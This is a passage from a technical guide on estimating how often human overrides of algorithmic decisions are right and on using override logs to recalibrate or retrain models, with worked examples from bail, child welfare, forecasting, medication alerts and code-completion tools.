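Random checks cost money, so developers often try to estimate the hidden outcomes from the visible ones. A standard method is inverse probability weighting, which counts each visible case more heavily if cases like it are rarely visible. Let *O* be 1 if the customer released the payment and 0 otherwise, let *Y* be 1 if the payment is a scam, and let *X* stand for the facts the bank has recorded. If *e*(*X*) is the probability that a customer releases a payment with those recorded facts, the estimated share of scams among *n* held payments is:

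(1/*n*) × Σ *O*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *e*(*X*ᵢ), summed over all *n* payments.

Suppose the only recorded fact is whether the customer has paid the payee before.

| | Held | Released | Scams among released | Weight | Estimated scams among held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 800 | 240 (30%) | 84 | 1/0.3 | 280 |
| Earlier payee | 200 | 160 (80%) | 16 | 1/0.8 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | | 300 |

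Customers released only 30% of the held payments to new payees, so each released payment represents 3.33 held ones. The method gives an estimate of 300 scams, or 30%. The true number in the example is 580, so the estimate misses almost half.

The method fails because it assumes that, among payments with the same recorded facts, customers release scams and genuine payments at the same rate. Since 35% of the released payments to new payees were scams, it assumes that 35% of the cancelled ones were too. But Ines released her payment because she knows her builder, which the bank does not record. Customers who knew their payees released many of the genuine payments, so scams made up a larger share of the cancelled payments than of the released ones.

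This conflict is hard to avoid in a system that learns from overrides. If overriding depended only on recorded facts and chance, the weighting would work, but the system would learn nothing new about the payee from an override. Overrides are most useful when users know something the system does not, and the weighting goes wrong in those same cases.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticizes earlier methods for learning from selectively observed outcomes because they assume away such hidden knowledge. It derives bounds instead of a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of measuring loss, when the decision-maker sees more than the records contain. To give a single answer, it must assume that whether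 an outcome is missing depends only on recorded facts, not on the outcome itself, and that every type of case has a real chance of being observed.

The second condition can fail even if users have no private knowledge. If every customer cancels payments to accounts opened that week, *e*(*X*) is zero for those payments and none are released to reweight. If one customer in 200 releases such a payment, that one payment has to represent all 200. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the records contain everything that matters.

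They propose using agreement among experts to fill some of the gaps. In lending, if many officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer would label those applicants as likely to default and add them to the training data. This takes little effort, but it carries the same risk as amplification bias, because the model learns any prejudice that the officers share.

A developer who uses bounds can make weaker assumptions and state them openly. The bank might assume only that a cancelled payment is at least as likely to be a scam as a released payment with the same recorded facts. In the example, this raises the lower bound from 10% to 30% and leaves the upper bound at 70%. The assumption is reasonable if most customers are like Ines. If scammers coached enough people like Paul, scams could be more common among the released payments, and the bank would need a random check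 to find out.

The same formula works well for the random check because the bank sets the probabilities itself. It selected one in ten cancelled payments, so each of the 48 scams the investigators found counts as ten.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When several people review similar cases, the more lenient reviewers approve some that stricter ones would reject, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these differences in leniency in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers even if they rely on unrecorded facts.

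Suppose the bank employs reviewers to decide on held payments and gives each of them 1,000 at random. A lenient reviewer releases 500, of which 150 are scams. A strict one releases 300, of which 60 are scams. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Take the 500 payments that the lenient reviewer released, since the bank can see how all of them turned out.
2. Use the model to hold the 200 riskiest of these, which leaves 300, as many as the strict reviewer released.
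3. Count the scams among the remaining 300 and compare them with the strict reviewer's 60.

If 45 scams remain, the model seems to have chosen better than the strict reviewer. The bank assigned the payments at random, so harder cases do not explain the strict reviewer's result.

The comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the lenient reviewer had already removed 500 payments, perhaps using knowledge that the model lacks. Working alone, the model might have released some of those. The bank also cannot use this method to test a model that would release 600 payments, because no reviewer released that many. It needs enough cases for each reviewer, and reviewers who differ enough in leniency, since there is little to compare if they all release about 400.

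Lakkaraju and colleagues used data on bail cases, which courts assign to judges almost at random, and found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the choice of reviewer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which outcomes become visible but does not otherwise affect the outcomes. This makes the assumptions explicit. In the bank's case, one assumption is that the choice of reviewer does not change how the customer deals with the payee. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* uses differences between judges to assess the overrides themselves.

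This method does not suit the bank's customers, because each decides on their own payments. A trusting customer may release more payments than a cautious one, but scammers may also target trusting customers more often, so the two may face different risks to begin with.

The bank can create a fair comparison by randomising something else, such as the warning. Suppose it shows the current warning for 1,000 held payments and a new one for another 1,000, chosen at random. With the current warning, customers release 400 payments, including 100 scams. With the new one, they release 450, including 90 scams. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of scams, so the new warning stopped 10 more. It also stopped 60 fewer genuine payments, because customers released 360 instead of 300. The bank learns both differences without knowing how many scams either group contained.

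D'Amour describes this as a central result of Ben-Michael and colleagues' framework. The total number of scams is unknown, but it cancels out when the bank subtracts one group from the other:

change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in the share of cases that are released scams − ℓ × change in the share of cases released.

With ℓ = 0.2, the new warning reduces the cost by 22 units per 1,000 payments. This comparison requires accurate outcomes for the released payments, which customers' reports may not provide.

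A trial like this cannot fully evaluate a model that would decide alone, because it may accept cases that both groups of people refused. But the trial can narrow the bounds on the model's results more than a comparison with the most lenient reviewers would. Suppose a model would approve 500 of every 1,000 loan applicants. In one batch of 1,000, careful officers approve 250 of those 500 who repay and 20 who default. In another batch, generous officers approve 230 who repay and 90 who default. Since the lender assigned applicants at random, the two batches should be alike. So at least 250 of the model's 500 would repay and at least 90 would default, which leaves 160 uncertain. The generous officers' results alone would leave 180 uncertain, and the careful officers' would leave 230.

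### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

Hidden outcomes also affect how users learn to trust a system, and so when they override it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, models a doctor who decides whether to perform biopsies with the help of a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor at spotting disease. The doctor learns whether a patient was ill only by performing a biopsy, and without one does not change their opinion of the machine.

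The following figures are invented to fit the model. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill. A better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a worse machine flags 70% and 30%, and the doctor, using only their own judgment, would flag 80% and 20%. The doctor performs a biopsy if the chance of illness is at least 20%.

Suppose the machine is the better one and the doctor follows it. It flags 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, and the doctor biopsies all 260. The doctor reasons that a better machine is about 1.3 times as likely as a worse one to flag an ill patient, but only a third as likely to flag a healthy one, so it takes more than four correct flags to make up for one false alarm. The doctor sees only 2.25 correct flags per false alarm, and so comes to trust the better machine less.

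Once trust is low enough, the doctor relies on their own judgment again. The biopsies now include patients whom the doctor suspected and the machine cleared, so the doctor sees the machine being right about healthy people. Trust recovers, and the doctor starts following the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle repeats forever if illness is rare enough, below about 33% with these figures. Above that level, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is better.

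The opposite error can occur when illness is common. If 750 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the doctor requires a correspondingly higher chance of illness before acting, a worse machine produces 525 correct flags and 75 false alarms. With seven correct flags per false alarm, a doctor who already follows the machine trusts it more and more. A doctor who is sceptical at first tests it against their own judgment and may discover that it is worse. In this example, when more than about 65% of patients are ill, which of these happens depends partly on chance.

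This can go wrong even if neither doctor is averse to machines. De Véricourt and Gurkan also show that doctors who give extra weight to the machine's mistakes can permanently reject a better machine if that bias is strong enough.

The errors disappear if the doctor always learns whether the machine was right, or takes proper account of the cases without a biopsy. In the example with 200 ill patients, the better machine leaves 740 patients unflagged and the worse one leaves 620, so the number of unflagged patients helps show which machine the doctor has. The doctor could also compare the share of flags that prove correct, which is 69% for the better machine and 37% for the worse one. Both comparisons require a record of every recommendation, including those that led to no action, and a rough idea of how common illness is.

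At the bank, releasing a payment is the equivalent of the biopsy. Customers released the payment in 400 of the 1,000 holds, and 300 of those payments were genuine, so the bank was wrong in 75% of the holds that customers tested. It was wrong in only 42% of all holds, because most of the scams it caught were among the cancelled payments. Customers who judge the bank by the holds they tested will therefore trust its warnings less than they should.

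## How often people are right when they override

In several real settings, researchers have seen enough of the outcomes to judge people's overrides. The results vary widely, from bail judges who mostly did worse than an algorithm to hotline workers who avoided many of the errors they would have made by following a faulty risk score.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, is the closest study of individual decision-makers. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw scores for each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The law required them to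 release most defendants while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low. It allowed no other aim, so misconduct is a reasonable measure of their decisions.

As in contraction, the economists compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strict judges do not look skilled merely because they release few defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge can therefore do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants' risk differently.

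Some of the defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so selective labels hide part of the answer. The economists estimate it from the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges:

1. They take all defendants at or below a certain risk score and work out, for each judge, the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. They fit a line through the 62 judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value at that point estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
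3. They repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, allowing for chance differences.

The economists estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The result depends on how accurate the extended line is. When the economists extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

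These percentages are shares of judges, not of overrides. A judge who makes ten overrides that improve on the algorithm and twelve that do equal harm counts as worse than the algorithm. A developer therefore can't conclude that a given override has a 90% chance of being wrong.

The differences between judges were fairly stable, so luck alone does not explain them. The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how far the judge's misconduct rate would be above the algorithm's in the later half. When the predicted gap was one point larger, the actual gap was 0.69 points larger on average.

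To find out what distinguishes the better judges, the economists sort judges into two groups. They call judges high-skill if the estimated probability that they do worse than the algorithm is below 90%. This lenient test includes some judges who are probably worse than the algorithm. Even so, the high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

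Judges in the high-skill group overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of hiring, however, managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires, so a high override rate may be a warning sign in one setting and uninformative in another. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict a judge's skill. A past career in law enforcement was the only characteristic that did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

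Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The economists trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, then estimated how much misconduct the predicted decisions would have led to. High-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while low-skill judges' led to more. The other factors the judges considered seem to have helped the high-skill group and misled the low-skill group.

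Some of this extra information was in the written report on each defendant. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which did predict misconduct. After low-skill judges held a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the share of defendants they released in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The economists present these explanations as suggestive, since nobody assigned judges to use particular kinds of information.

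### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. For more than a year, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the score staff saw was sometimes wrong. Most of the errors were small, but researchers could use them to check whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

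De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared calls that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

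Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The only clear difference was among the highest scores, where the software flagged some calls for mandatory investigation and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault.

In a later analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared calls with the same correct score. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a call with a false flag than a similar call without one, and investigations of falsely flagged calls seemed less likely to lead to services. With only 41 falsely flagged calls, neither difference was statistically significant at the researchers' 1% level. The earlier and later analyses could both be right if a false flag influences staff, but less than a true flag does.

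The fault also did not affect calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low tended to be riskier than other calls with the same correct score, so staff may have responded to signs of danger without noticing anything wrong with the score. The overrides would be informative to a developer either way. But the errors were unusually easy to correct, because staff could still look up the records that the software had read as zeros. In an ordinary model error, the software has read the records correctly, and staff may have no better information. The studies do not establish what share of all overrides were right, since nobody investigated the calls that staff turned away.

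### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

With sales forecasts, researchers can count correct overrides more directly, because later sales show whether the software or the person was closer. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined how supply chain planners adjust an AI system's forecasts, using 30 million daily forecasts for individual products in the shops of a large European grocery retailer. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where Khosrowabadi and Hoberg work, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million. Half of the changes improved the forecast, but on average the changes did not make forecasts more accurate.

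Planners raised forecasts by large amounts, such as doubling a product's expected sales, more often than they lowered them. These increases were often inaccurate, while decreases were more accurate. Some planners also corrected for discounts or weather that the software had already included. But when planners had information the software lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a change improved the forecast could exceed 70%.

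The same asymmetry had appeared more than a decade earlier with simpler statistical forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which they attribute to optimism. Yet in three of the companies they studied, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm, probably because planners make large changes only for a specific reason but can make small ones out of habit. Petropoulos (2016) notes that one organisation in the 2009 study adjusted 91% of its forecasts. Its planners are unlikely to have had useful private information about nearly all of them.

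Besides optimism, empty shelves may help explain why lowered forecasts look more accurate than raised ones. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 loaves, a planner lowers this to 60, and the shop stocks 60. It cannot sell more than 60, so the planner's forecast looks perfect even if customers wanted 100. If the planner instead raises the forecast to 140 and the shop stocks that many, it sells 100 and the error is visible. Anyone who measures accuracy by sales without correcting for empty shelves will therefore overestimate the accuracy of decreases. This is another form of the selective labels problem, and a developer should rule it out before deciding to trust planners more when they lower a forecast.

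The value of an adjustment also depends on what the planner is forecasting. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which people added most to machine forecasts when the time horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Daily forecasts for one product in one shop have a short horizon and are often uncertain, which may help explain why the grocery planners did no better than even.

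Companies usually care more about profit than forecast accuracy. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how overrides affected profit at a car-parts retailer. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that organisations should reconsider how much power they give managers to override, although the effect may differ between groups of decisions.

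### Medication alerts

Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor's order might harm the patient. Singh and colleagues cite override rates of 46% to 96%, but these rates don't measure how often clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts. Reviews such as *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore also examine whether the overrides were appropriate.

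*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of them. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The 68% figure may not apply to clinicians who override less often.

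A high share of appropriate overrides does not always show good judgment. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports a review of 382 alerts for 20 medications, of which only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, because they expected those alerts to be less relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts. Even if those included all 28 relevant alerts, the other 172 (86%) were irrelevant. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have had about as high a share of appropriate overrides. Of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override, at least 154 were also irrelevant.

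How often clinicians are right to override also depends on the type of alert. Clinicians at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The researchers assessed 307 alerts in detail and found that clinicians were most often wrong when they overrode drug allergy warnings. A developer who saw only the 95% figure might show fewer alerts of every type, removing some of the warnings that patients most need.

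All of these judgments rely on medical records, so a reviewer may call an override inappropriate when the clinician had a good reason that nobody wrote down. The figures measure whether the decision was reasonable rather than how the patient did, and an appropriate override can still turn out badly.

### Why the results differ

Access to private information explains part of the difference. The hotline workers had heard the call and could search the county's records. Bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. But extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter, and most of the bail judges apparently could not.

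Feedback may also affect how often people are right when they override. Bail judges may rarely learn from their own mistakes, because when a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the new case. Planners can compare a forecast with sales soon afterwards, but the grocery planners were still right only half the time, so quick feedback alone is not enough to make overrides reliable. None of these studies varied how much feedback people received, so its effect on the quality of their overrides is a conjecture.

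The evidence on incentives is better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. Both results fit McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge incurs a personal penalty if a bad outcome follows an override.

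People may also override to serve a goal that the study does not measure. In Allegheny County, the score alone would have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases, a gap of 15 points. Staff who saw the score investigated 62% and 53% of these cases, a gap of 9 points. About a third of the bail judges likewise produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. Smaller disparities do not count in people's favor when a study measures only the accuracy of predictions.

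The quality of the system has a more mechanical effect. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the probability that a user overrides a wrong recommendation, and *b* the probability that the user overrides a right one. The share of overrides that are right is:

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

With the fictitious bank's figures (*w* = 42%, *a* = 71% and *b* = 17%), the formula gives 75% as the share of released payments that were genuine. If the bank improves its model until only 10% of holds are on genuine payments, and customers behave exactly as before, that share falls to just under a third. Customers are still as good at telling builders from fraudsters, but fewer of the holds are mistakes.

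In the bail study, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when the economists replaced the court's simple scoring system with a more accurate machine-learning model, even though the judges' decisions had not changed. A reliability figure from an old version of a system therefore does not carry over to a new one. The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, transfers better because it does not directly depend on how often the system is wrong, but it can still change if the new version removes the easy mistakes and leaves the hard ones.

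### What a pooled average hides

Suppose two planners, Anna and Ben, each change 500 forecasts for similar products. Half of their changes improve the forecast, as in the grocery data. The other figures here are invented.

| | Increases that helped | Decreases that helped | All changes that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 140 of 400 (35%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Ben | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
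| Both | 290 of 700 (41%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

A developer who knew only the pooled 50% would assume every change was as likely to be wrong as right. They would underrate Ben's decreases, which are right three times out of four, and overrate Anna's increases. Scoring each planner separately would not fix this. Ben is 20 points ahead of Anna overall but only 15 points ahead in each direction, and the rest of his lead comes from lowering forecasts more often. If the developer used Ben's overall score of 60%, they would still overrate his increases and underrate his decreases.

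The direction of an override matters outside retail too. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing in Maryland, where human error had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly high. An override that reduced a sentence was therefore more likely to correct an error than the overall override rate would suggest, while the absence of an override was weak evidence that a low recommendation was right.

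The bank's customers were right more often when they released payments to payees they had paid before. Of these 160 payments, 144 (90%) were genuine, compared with 156 of the 240 (65%) released to new payees. The pooled figure of 75% understates accuracy for previous payees and overstates it for new ones. It also doesn't measure how often customers would be right if they asked the bank to stop a payment it had let through.

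Estimating reliability separately for each person, direction and type of case quickly leaves very few observations in each group. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, and its estimates were still generally too imprecise to establish how well each individual judge performed. One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from a small sample towards the average of a larger group. If *k* of a person's *n* overrides were right and the group average is *p*, a simple version is:

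estimated reliability = (*k* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*).

The number *m* sets how many observations the group average is worth. It should be large if people in the group are similar and small if they differ a lot. Suppose a new planner has lowered ten forecasts and improved eight of them. With a group average of 70% and *m* = 20, the estimate is 73% rather than 80%. If the planner later reaches 160 improvements out of 200, the estimate rises to 79%.

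Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance but does not make unequal caseloads comparable. A planner who handles only new products may have a poor record because nobody can forecast them well. The bail study avoided this problem because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Most organisations send the hardest cases to their most experienced staff. A developer who compares raw success rates in such an organisation could give the least weight to the people whose overrides are most useful.

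## Ways to update a system from its overrides

A developer who knows how often people are right when they override still has to decide how the system should use that information. The methods below run from those that assume little about overrides to those that let overrides directly shape the model's behaviour. The later methods can teach a system more, but they do more damage if the overrides are wrong.

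### Counting overrides as an alarm

The most cautious way to use an override log is to calculate what share of each type of decision users overrode, then investigate the types with a high share. The developer does not change the system until someone has looked at the cases.

Suppose the developer flags a type of decision once users have overridden more than half of at least three decisions. After three decisions, that takes two or three overrides. If users override this type 40% of the time in the long run, the probability of a flag is:

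3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The rule therefore raises a false alarm 35% of the time. It is also 35% likely to miss a type that users override 60% of the time. More decisions make both errors less common:

| Decisions | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 40% | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 30 | 10% | 82% |
| 100 | 2% | 97% |

These figures assume that the developer checks once. If the software applies the rule after every decision from the third onwards, it has a 59% chance of eventually flagging the 40% type, usually because of a few early overrides. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of decisions in advance and setting a stricter limit. For example, a type with a true rate of exactly 50% would reach 20 overrides in 30 decisions only about 5% of the time.

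A high override rate does not prove that a system is miscalibrated, even when it is measured on thousands of decisions. Suppose prescribing software warns doctors whenever it estimates the chance of serious harm to be at least 10%, because a missed warning is much worse than an unnecessary one. Even if these estimates are perfectly calibrated, nine in ten warnings at exactly 10% are unnecessary, and doctors should override most of them.

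A low override rate can be just as misleading. The fictitious bank's customers released 40% of held payments, too few to trigger the alarm. But if the held payments had an average score of 0.85, the scores were far too high, since only 58% of those payments were scams.

### Recalibrating the scores and moving the threshold

To correct the scores, a developer needs outcomes as well as counts. A standard method is Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt published in 1999. For scores *s* that are already probabilities, it works as follows:

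1. Collect cases with known outcomes that the developer did not use to train the model.
2. Convert each score into log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)).
3. Find the numbers *A* and *B* that make the observed outcomes most probable under the formula: corrected score = σ(*A* × log-odds + *B*).
4. Apply the formula to new scores and choose a new threshold.

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the model of clinicians' choices. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0, the scores do not change. An *A* between 0 and 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a negative *B* lowers them all.

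Suppose half of the bank's 1,000 held payments had a score of 0.75 and half had a score of 0.95. Investigators find that 45% of the lower-scoring payments and 71% of the higher-scoring ones were scams. Platt scaling then gives *A* = 0.59 and *B* = −0.85, and a score of 0.85 becomes 0.54.

The bank also has to reconsider its threshold. If it keeps 0.70, it will no longer hold any of the 500 lower-scoring payments, 225 of which are scams. To keep holding the same payments, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.41. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a scam through causes a loss of 1, stopping a genuine payment causes a loss of ℓ, and a hold always stops the payment, the bank should hold a payment when the probability of a scam is above ℓ / (1 + ℓ). With ℓ = 0.2, that is 17%. The bank should then hold more payments than it does now, so a developer who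 decided to hold fewer because customers had released 300 genuine payments would move the threshold in the wrong direction.

The result also depends on which outcomes the developer fits. The bank has four options:

| Outcome | Payments covered | Share counted as scams |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's response, with a release counted as genuine and a cancellation as a scam | All 1,000 held | 60% |
| Customer's report | 400 released | 16.5% |
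| Checked outcome | 400 released | 25% |
| Checked outcome | Random sample of all held | About 58% |

Customers' reports give a figure that is much too low because they miss most of the scams. Customers' responses give almost the right figure, but only because their two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If scammers coached customers into releasing another 100 scams, this figure would fall to 50% even though the number of scams had not changed. Only the random sample, of the four, is reliable for all held payments.

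Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with a fairly small sample, but the true relationship may not follow the curve it assumes. Isotonic regression, a common alternative, allows any curve that never falls as the score rises, but it needs more data because it can otherwise fit chance variations.

When a developer wants to predict how the user will respond, the user's response is the right outcome to fit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a filter that Parth Thakkar found in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2022. A logistic regression model scored each new suggestion using 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

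### Treating the override as a corrected label

A developer who wants the model to distinguish cases that it now scores alike can retrain it with the user's answer as the label. If *x*ᵢ is a case, *y*ᵢ′ the user's answer and *w*ᵢ the weight of the example, training minimises:

−Σ *w*ᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ).

P(*y*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's answer. A weight of zero removes the example. A developer could set other weights based on the type of override or the user's capability.

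The bank could also use the likelihood ratio to set the weights. Suppose a payment has a corrected score of 0.54, so it has a 46% chance of being genuine. The bank's customers are about four times as likely to release a genuine payment as a scam, so a release raises that chance to about 78%. The bank could enter the payment in the training data twice, as genuine with a weight of 0.78 and as a scam with a weight of 0.22. The bank would need checked cases to estimate the ratio.

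Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used programmers' corrections as labels for CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as people type. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it each day and made an average of 273 requests each. The training data came from the code that they left in place:

1. The software records the code immediately before and after the cursor when the tool receives a request.
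2. It follows the gap between these two blocks until the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the blocks.
3. It takes the code now in the gap as the correct answer to the original request.
4. A language model shortens this answer to the piece the programmer needed at the time.
5. Further checks remove broken code, passwords, and cases where the answer conflicts with whether the tool should have suggested anything.

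The main training set had 50,000 examples. About one in eleven had an empty answer, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With more of these, the model made too few suggestions. Dong and colleagues also reduced the number of very short answers, such as closing brackets, because the model could already produce them.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The tool's share of all the code they wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, the new model had a higher acceptance rate than the earlier one (37.55% compared with 25.01%) and accounted for a larger share of the code (40.58% compared with 36.05%).

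The gains inside the company were measured over time, with no comparison group that kept the old model, so other changes may have contributed. A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions, although Dong and colleagues describe both measures as impossible to game. The increase in the tool's share of all code is evidence against this explanation, but a 3-point rise is much less impressive than a 10-point one.

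The method assumes that the code programmers leave behind is correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this code may be a quick workaround. It may also contain a mistake from the tool that the programmer accepted without reading, in which case retraining teaches the model to repeat it.

### Treating an edit as a preference

An edited answer can be better than the original without being good. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, therefore compare copying the edited text with learning only that the user preferred it. For a request *x*, let *y* be the model's response and *y′* the user's edited version. A standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the following loss for each pair:

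−log σ(β × [log(π(*y′*|*x*) / π₀(*y′*|*x*)) − log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))]).

Here π is the probability of a response under the new model and π₀ is its probability under the original model. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the edited version and halves the probability of the original response, the loss falls to 0.22.

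The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also fall to 0.22 if training halved the probability of the edited version and cut the probability of the original response to an eighth of its earlier value. A model can therefore reach a low loss while becoming less likely to write what the user wanted.

Misra and colleagues assume that users change a worse response into a better one more often than the reverse, and that the ratio depends on how much better the response is. For example, if an ideal system would write *y′* three times as often as *y*, they assume users change *y* into *y′* three times as often as they change *y′* into *y*. People who edit out of habit do not fit this assumption. A planner who adjusts nearly every forecast produces a preference pair each time, whether or not the new forecast is better.

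The experiments used a language model as the user, with hidden preferences for how emails and summaries should be written. A thorough user edited each response to meet all of these preferences, while a partial user edited it to meet only some. The table below shows how much the thorough user later edited each trained model's responses, relative to their length. Lower figures are better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
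|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, copying worked much better when the training edits were thorough. Misra and colleagues predicted this, because a model that copies partial edits learns to stop halfway. Preference pairs did better than copying when the edits were partial, but when the edits were thorough, they left the model worse than before training. For emails, preference pairs beat copying with both kinds of edit, so thoroughness explains only part of the results.

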